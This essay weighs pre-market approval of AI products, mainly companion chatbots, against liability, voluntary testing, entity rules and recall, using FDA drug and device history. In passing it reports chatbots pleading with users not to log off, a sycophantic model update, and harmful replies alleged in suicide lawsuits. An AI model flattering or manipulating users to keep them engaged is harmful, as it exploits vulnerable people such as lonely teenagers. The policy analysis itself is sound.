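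Officials have more reason to fear allowing a harmful product than delaying a useful one. *Why the FDA Has an Incentive to Delay the Introduction*, an essay by critics of the agency, points out that reporters can film a boy whom a drug has injured, and Congress can question the officials who approved it. If a boy dies while a drug that would have cured him is under review, his parents may never hear of the drug. The essay quotes Henry Miller, who led the FDA team that reviewed genetically engineered insulin in the early 1980s. The team was ready to recommend approval after four months, when the average review took more than two and a half years. Miller's supervisor agreed that the evidence was compelling but refused to sign in case anything went wrong, saying "think how bad it will look that we approved the drug so quickly".

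The essay also argues that approving a bad drug is a self-correcting error, because injuries lead to complaints, lawsuits and reviews. That is true of rare and striking injuries. But Vioxx stayed on sale for five years because heart attacks are common, which made the extra ones it caused hard to notice. A chatbot that slightly raised the suicide rate could go undetected for longer.

Suppose a new therapy chatbot would either prevent 500 suicides a year or cause 500, and a review would reveal which. Let p be the chance that the bot is harmful, D the deaths it would cause before somebody removed it, and C the lives it would save during the review if it is good. The review saves lives on balance when

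p × D > (1 − p) × C

| Length of the review | Time a harmful bot would otherwise stay on sale | Chance of harm above which the review saves lives |
|---|---|---|
| 10 months | 3 years | 22% |
| 10 months | 6 months | 63% |
| 1 month | 3 years | 3% |
| 1 month | 6 months | 14% |

Good monitoring therefore weakens the case for approval, and quick reviews strengthen it. The table overstates the benefits of approval because it assumes that reviewers never make mistakes. If a ten-month review caught only half of the harmful bots, the 22% in the first row would rise to about 36%. The review might catch far fewer of the bots that increase suicides, because no trial of ordinary size can show whether a chatbot raises or lowers the suicide rate.

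### New drugs after 1962

The best-known estimate of what drug approval costs patients is in the economist Sam Peltzman's *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation* (1973). Peltzman counted the drugs introduced in the United States that contained a new chemical. There were an average of 41.5 a year from 1951 to 1962, but only 16.1 a year from 1963 to 1970, after Congress had required proof that drugs worked.

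Peltzman estimated what would have happened without the law by building a statistical model from the years before it. The model predicted the number of new drugs from how many prescriptions Americans bought, how much they spent on doctors, and how many new drugs companies had already introduced. It predicted about 41 a year for the 1960s, so Peltzman attributed the whole fall to the law.

The fall in new drugs would have helped consumers if the missing drugs had been useless. Peltzman assumed that doctors and patients stop buying drugs that disappoint them, so a drug's sales over time reflect its value. New drugs kept their sales no better after the law than before it, which suggested that the FDA was not screening out the worst ones. He concluded that the law cost consumers as much as a 5 to 10% tax on their drug purchases.

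Critics replied that companies might have run out of easy discoveries. Grabowski and Vernon (1977), in *Consumer Protection Regulation in Ethical Drugs*, tested this by comparing the United States with Britain, where the rules were looser. The research cost of each new drug rose in both countries, which suggests that American law was not the only cause. But it rose more in the United States, where Grabowski and Vernon estimated that regulation had roughly doubled the cost. Peltzman was probably right that the law reduced the supply of new drugs, but attributing the whole fall to it went too far.

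Peltzman's assumption about learning from experience is weaker. A doctor can tell that a sleeping pill doesn't work, but not that a painkiller roughly doubles the small yearly risk of heart attacks, strokes and similar events, as Vioxx did. Many ineffective drugs also stayed on the market. The 1962 law led the FDA to re-examine medicines it had cleared since 1938, and by 1984 the agency had judged 1,051 of 3,443 products ineffective. Peltzman's 1973 paper also left out safety, which he treated separately, so the figure of 5 to 10% doesn't count any injuries the law prevented.

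Newer evidence comes from medical devices, which the FDA sometimes moves into a class with lighter rules. *Regulating the Innovators* (Rogers, 2025) compared the types of device that the agency had moved with similar types that it had not. When the FDA moved devices out of the strictest class, patent filings and applications to the agency rose by 140 to 315%. Serious injuries and other adverse events also rose, but the increase could be due to chance. When the FDA moved devices from the middle class to the lightest, 72% more new companies entered the market, the price of procedures using the devices fell by 32%, and serious adverse events became less common.

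Rogers gives two explanations for the improvement in safety. Companies whose devices had passed FDA review could use that as a defence in court, and losing the defence gave them a reason to be more careful. The devices were also mature, meaning engineers already knew how they tended to fail. Rogers found that relaxing the rules early, while companies are still discovering a product's faults, can raise the risk. These findings support light rules for software that transcribes a doctor's notes, but less strongly for companion bots, whose faults researchers are still discovering.

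### Review times and release dates

After Kevin Hassett compared AI models with FDA drugs in May 2026, opponents pointed to the agency's record. *An FDA for AI Would Make America Less Safe* gives the example of propranolol, a heart drug the FDA approved in 1968, three years after it became available in Europe. The agency took years longer to approve it for high blood pressure, and the essay cites estimates that delays to this drug and related ones caused thousands of deaths a year. However, American doctors could already prescribe propranolol off-label for high blood pressure, so the approval dates may overstate how long patients waited.

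The same essay contrasts the 10 to 15 years it takes to develop a drug with the 10 to 15 months for which a typical AI model stays in use. Discovery, laboratory work and trials take up most of those years, so the fairer comparison is with the FDA's review, which takes ten months, or six for a priority drug. Even ten months is slow for AI. If Anthropic had applied for approval of Claude Fable 5 on the day it released the model in June 2026, a ten-month review would have ended in April 2027, seven months after Fable 5.1 came out.

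How much users would lose by waiting depends on what they can use in the meantime. A patient waiting for a heart drug loses a great deal if there is no other good treatment. The programmers in Hua's study, who could use an older model, seem to have lost little when Fable 5 disappeared. A constant delay also would not necessarily slow progress. If every model arrived six months late and nothing else changed, users would always be six months behind, but models would improve at the same pace. Progress would slow if companies needed feedback from millions of users to build the next version, or if the cost of review led them to attempt fewer versions.

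People may also turn to something worse while they wait for a product to be approved. Mulligan (2021), in *Peltzman Revisited*, found that the fast approval of Covid vaccines brought enormous benefits. He argues that estimates of the harm from FDA delays should include the harm from unproven remedies that people use before an approved treatment exists. If a regulator held back a carefully designed companion bot, some teenagers would use a carelessly designed one from a foreign website.

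A faster review would reduce these costs, but it could also miss safety problems. Congress introduced fees and review deadlines for the FDA in 1992. According to Harvard Magazine's *Prescription for Error?* (2008), Daniel Carpenter, a historian of the FDA, has linked those deadlines to later safety problems with the approved drugs.

### Big companies, officials and foreign rivals

Approval costs about the same whether a product has a thousand users or a hundred million, so it burdens small companies most. Rogers cites a survey in which device makers, most of them young firms, put the average cost of bringing a product through the FDA's middle route at $24 million, and through the strictest at $75 million. American Action Forum's *AI Companions* counted 337 companion apps earning revenue in 2025 and expected them to take in about $120 million in total that year. That is roughly $356,000 each,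 so a $24 million approval would equal nearly 70 years of revenue for the average app.

Few of those apps would survive such a rule. Some supporters would welcome that, since a careless small company can hurt a child as badly as a large one. But the remaining companies would be large ones such as OpenAI and Meta, whose products first raised many of the concerns.

The same thing seems to have happened with medicines. Grabowski and Vernon found that 51 companies introduced at least one new drug in the United States between 1957 and 1961, but only 23 did between 1967 and 1971. The four largest companies' share of new-drug sales rose from 24% to 48.7%, although their share of all drug sales barely changed. A regulator could reduce this effect by reviewing only products with many users, as Gary Marcus proposed to the Senate. A product with few users would then reach the market untested, but it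 could harm fewer people before it grew large enough for review.

Companies can also gain influence over the agency that judges them. The AI Now Institute, which is broadly sympathetic to the FDA's methods, warns that drug makers' fees pay for the FDA's reviews and that the agency must regularly submit its budgets to those companies. Staff also move between the agency and the industry. An AI regulator might be more vulnerable, because only five to ten American companies develop the most advanced models. If they paid for the reviews, losing any one of them would leave the regulator short of money. Congress could pay for the reviews from taxes instead, but it would then argue over the budget every year.

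Officials may also favour or punish companies for political reasons. The Cato Institute expects this from an AI agency, and thinks the risk is greater because chatbots produce speech. Yet Cato accepts that a process set by Congress would offer more protection than the private negotiations over Fable 5, since the agency would have to publish its reasons and hear appeals. An approval law could therefore reduce favouritism where officials already have improvised ways to stop a model, but increase it where they have none.

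One argument against domestic rules is that they give the lead to foreign companies, especially Chinese ones. After 1962, American drug companies did more often launch new drugs abroad before selling them at home. Grabowski and Vernon report that 38 of the 57 American-discovered drugs that reached Britain between 1960 and 1962 had gone on sale in the United States first. Between 1972 and 1974, only 8 of 28 had, and 12 were not on sale in the United States at all. *Rx More Regulation or Better Therapies* reported that from 1962 to 1979, three to four times as many new drugs were available only in Britain as only in the United States.

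Those figures show that Americans waited longer for drugs, but they don't show that American companies lost to foreign ones, since many of the drugs launched in Britain were American. An approval law would also apply to a Chinese chatbot sold in the United States. American companies would be at a disadvantage if the law delayed training or internal use, or if foreign customers switched to a rival while a model was under review. Neither risk is a strong reason to let companies offer children an untested companion bot.

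### Safety when rivals don't have to follow

Bernstein argues that competition makes companion bots more dangerous. Suppose two apps have five million users each, and both plead with people who try to log off. If one stops pleading, a million of its users might move to the other. If a rule makes both stop, neither loses users to the other. Bernstein concludes that competition keeps any company from being careful alone, and that a common minimum standard would let them all be careful.

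There is some evidence that users reward the riskier design. In the experiments by Cheng and colleagues, people trusted a flattering model more and were more willing to use it again. Users who tried OpenAI's sycophantic update before its release also liked it. Neither test measured whether people would leave a more candid bot. The pressure also depends on how a company earns money. Bernstein notes that AI companies are turning to advertising, which brings in more money the longer people use a product, whereas a monthly subscription brings in the same amount however long they use it.

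Companies sometimes act alone. Character.AI ended open-ended chat for teenagers when its rivals had not, although families had already sued it. Lawsuits, worried parents and bad publicity can therefore offset some of the pressure to keep users talking.

Bernstein's argument supports a common rule, but that rule doesn't have to be approval before sale. New York's law sets a minimum standard by listing features that bots may not use with minors, and companies can comply without waiting for permission. Approval has an advantage when the danger comes from how a whole product behaves over months rather than from a specific feature, because nobody can write a rule against it in advance.

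### Evidence nobody else would pay for

A stronger argument for approval is that it produces knowledge. Kapczynski (2018), in *Dangerous Times*, argues that this is the FDA's main function, ahead of protecting people from their own choices or certifying quality. Trials are expensive, and anyone can use the results once a company publishes them, so an unregulated market will produce too few trials. Patents only partly solve this, because a company with a patent on a drug profits from evidence that the drug works but has an incentive to avoid finding out that it is dangerous. A competitor could run a trial to look for harm, but all the other competitors would share the benefit.

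Kapczynski writes that Merck's scientists raised concerns early on about Vioxx's effects on the heart, yet none of the studies the company ran to win approval was designed to measure that risk. The example also counts against the FDA, which approved the drug without such a study, and it shows that approval produces knowledge only about the questions a regulator thinks to ask.

Some critics would let private bodies certify drugs in competition with the FDA. Kapczynski replies that reviewing a drug is far more demanding than rating a hotel. A typical application runs to hundreds of thousands of pages, and FDA staff may rerun the company's analyses and check individual patients' records. A private body would need the same data and expertise, and a way to make companies hand over the data.

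The problem may be worse for chatbots. A company that paid for a year-long trial of companion bots would damage its own business if the trial found that they made teenagers lonelier, and every rival could advertise the result if it found that they helped. Companies sometimes pay for this research voluntarily, as when OpenAI helped run and publish a trial of ChatGPT that 981 adults completed. But that trial had no group that went without a chatbot, and a regulator would probably have required one.

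The AI Now Institute adds that doctors and insurers act as a second check on medicines, because they can refuse to prescribe or pay for a drug if the published evidence doesn't persuade them. Nobody plays that role when a 13-year-old downloads a companion bot, so a regulator's mistake would be more likely to go unchallenged.

Approval may also help companies by making buyers trust their products. A parent might let a child use an approved homework helper but not an unknown one. Asterisk's *Reputation (FDA's Version)* describes how the FDA came to be admired by the public and broadly accepted by scientists. That reputation took decades to earn and can fade. *Embattled Past, Uncertain Future*, a recent study of the FDA, describes political polarisation, falling trust in institutions and the pandemic as unprecedented challenges for the agency. A new AI regulator would face the same political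 climate without the FDA's reputation.

### Four alternatives

The table compares approval with four other ways of making AI products safer. Governments can combine them.

| Approach | Delay before release | What people learn | Pressure on companies | Help for people already harmed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approval before sale | Months | A great deal before release, about the harms the regulator asks about | Strong before release, weaker afterwards | None by itself, and it may block lawsuits |
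| Product liability | None | Details of particular cases, often years later | Strong on companies with money to lose | Damages for those who can prove the cause |
| Voluntary testing with government | Up to 30 days under the June order | Officials learn about dangerous abilities; the public learns little | Weak, unless officials can threaten something else | None |
| Rules for large developers | Depends on the rules | How a company handles risk, including before release | Strong on a few companies | None by itself |
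| Monitoring and recall | None | Actual harm, after it has happened | Depends on how likely a recall seems | None by itself |

Product liability law lets people sue over defective products. Sharkey (2024), in *A Products Liability Framework for AI*, sees it as the best tool for the period before regulators know what to require. Injured people sue, the evidence shows which risks are real, and regulators use it to write rules. Writing the rules too early could hold back useful products or lock in bad standards. The lawsuits over the deaths of Adam Raine and Bowen Wan have partly worked this way, by making public the chatbots' alleged replies to them.

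Companies take the threat of liability seriously. Sharkey recalls a 2023 Supreme Court hearing at which Google's lawyer said she was worried about product-liability claims, not defamation. But liability deters only companies that have something to lose. Rogers found that the safety improvements after deregulation came mostly from larger companies, because a small one can escape a big judgment by going bankrupt. The maker of an app that earns $356,000 a year is in that position. A law could require such companies to carry insurance, which would give insurers a reason to check their safeguards. Liability also does little to prevent a small rise in a common harm, because few families could prove that a chatbot caused their loss.

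Approval can take away the right to sue. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), the Supreme Court held that the FDA's full approval of a high-risk device blocks most claims under state law. The Regulatory Review's *Bridging the AI Regulatory Gap Through Product Liability* explains that devices cleared through the lighter 510(k) route don't get this protection, because the FDA has not fully reviewed their safety. If Congress applied the rule for high-risk devices to AI products, parents might be unable to sue over an approved companion bot. Sharkey proposes that courts let a case proceed if it reveals a risk the agency did not consider when it approved the product. Courts would then not keep reopening an honest company's approval, and the company would still have a reason to look for new dangers.

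Opponents of approval usually prefer voluntary testing. *An FDA for AI Would Make America Less Safe* recommends it along with technical standards, shared information about threats, and early access for people who defend computer systems. Voluntary testing is quick, and it suits dangers such as hacking, where officials have secret knowledge that companies lack. But a company can decline, and nobody has to publish the results. Cato's account of 2026 suggests that the arrangement was also not fully voluntary, because a company that refused could expect officials to use some other power against it. Testing for hacking ability also would not protect lonely teenagers who use AI products.

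Governments could regulate AI companies instead of individual models. In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) propose rules for any developer that spends more than a set amount on AI research or computing each year. Laws that single out models by the computing power used to train them can miss dangerous ones. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1-mini, a small model that beat many larger ones at mathematics and coding because it had learned to work through a problem before answering. It would almost certainly have fallen below the threshold in a California bill that the governor vetoed the same month. Ball and Ramakrishnan also show that the computing used in training is hard to measure, partly because it is unclear whether to count failed attempts or the computing used to generate training data.

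Rules for companies can cover dangers that no product review would find, such as an employee sabotaging safety systems. They also don't require a new decision for every update. Ball and Ramakrishnan leave open how strict the rules should be and say that other approaches may still be needed for narrower harms. A spending threshold set for the largest developers would cover ChatGPT but miss nearly all of the 337 companion apps.

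If a regulator monitored products and could recall them but did not have to approve them first, they would reach users immediately. Bernstein expects the threat of recall to make companies test more carefully, but that depends on the regulator being able to act quickly, which the FDA could not do with Makena. A recall law could avoid such delays by putting the burden of proof on the company. Once reports of serious harm passed a published limit and an investigation confirmed the excess, the company would have to show that its product was safe enough to stay on sale, as Matthew Raine asked of OpenAI.
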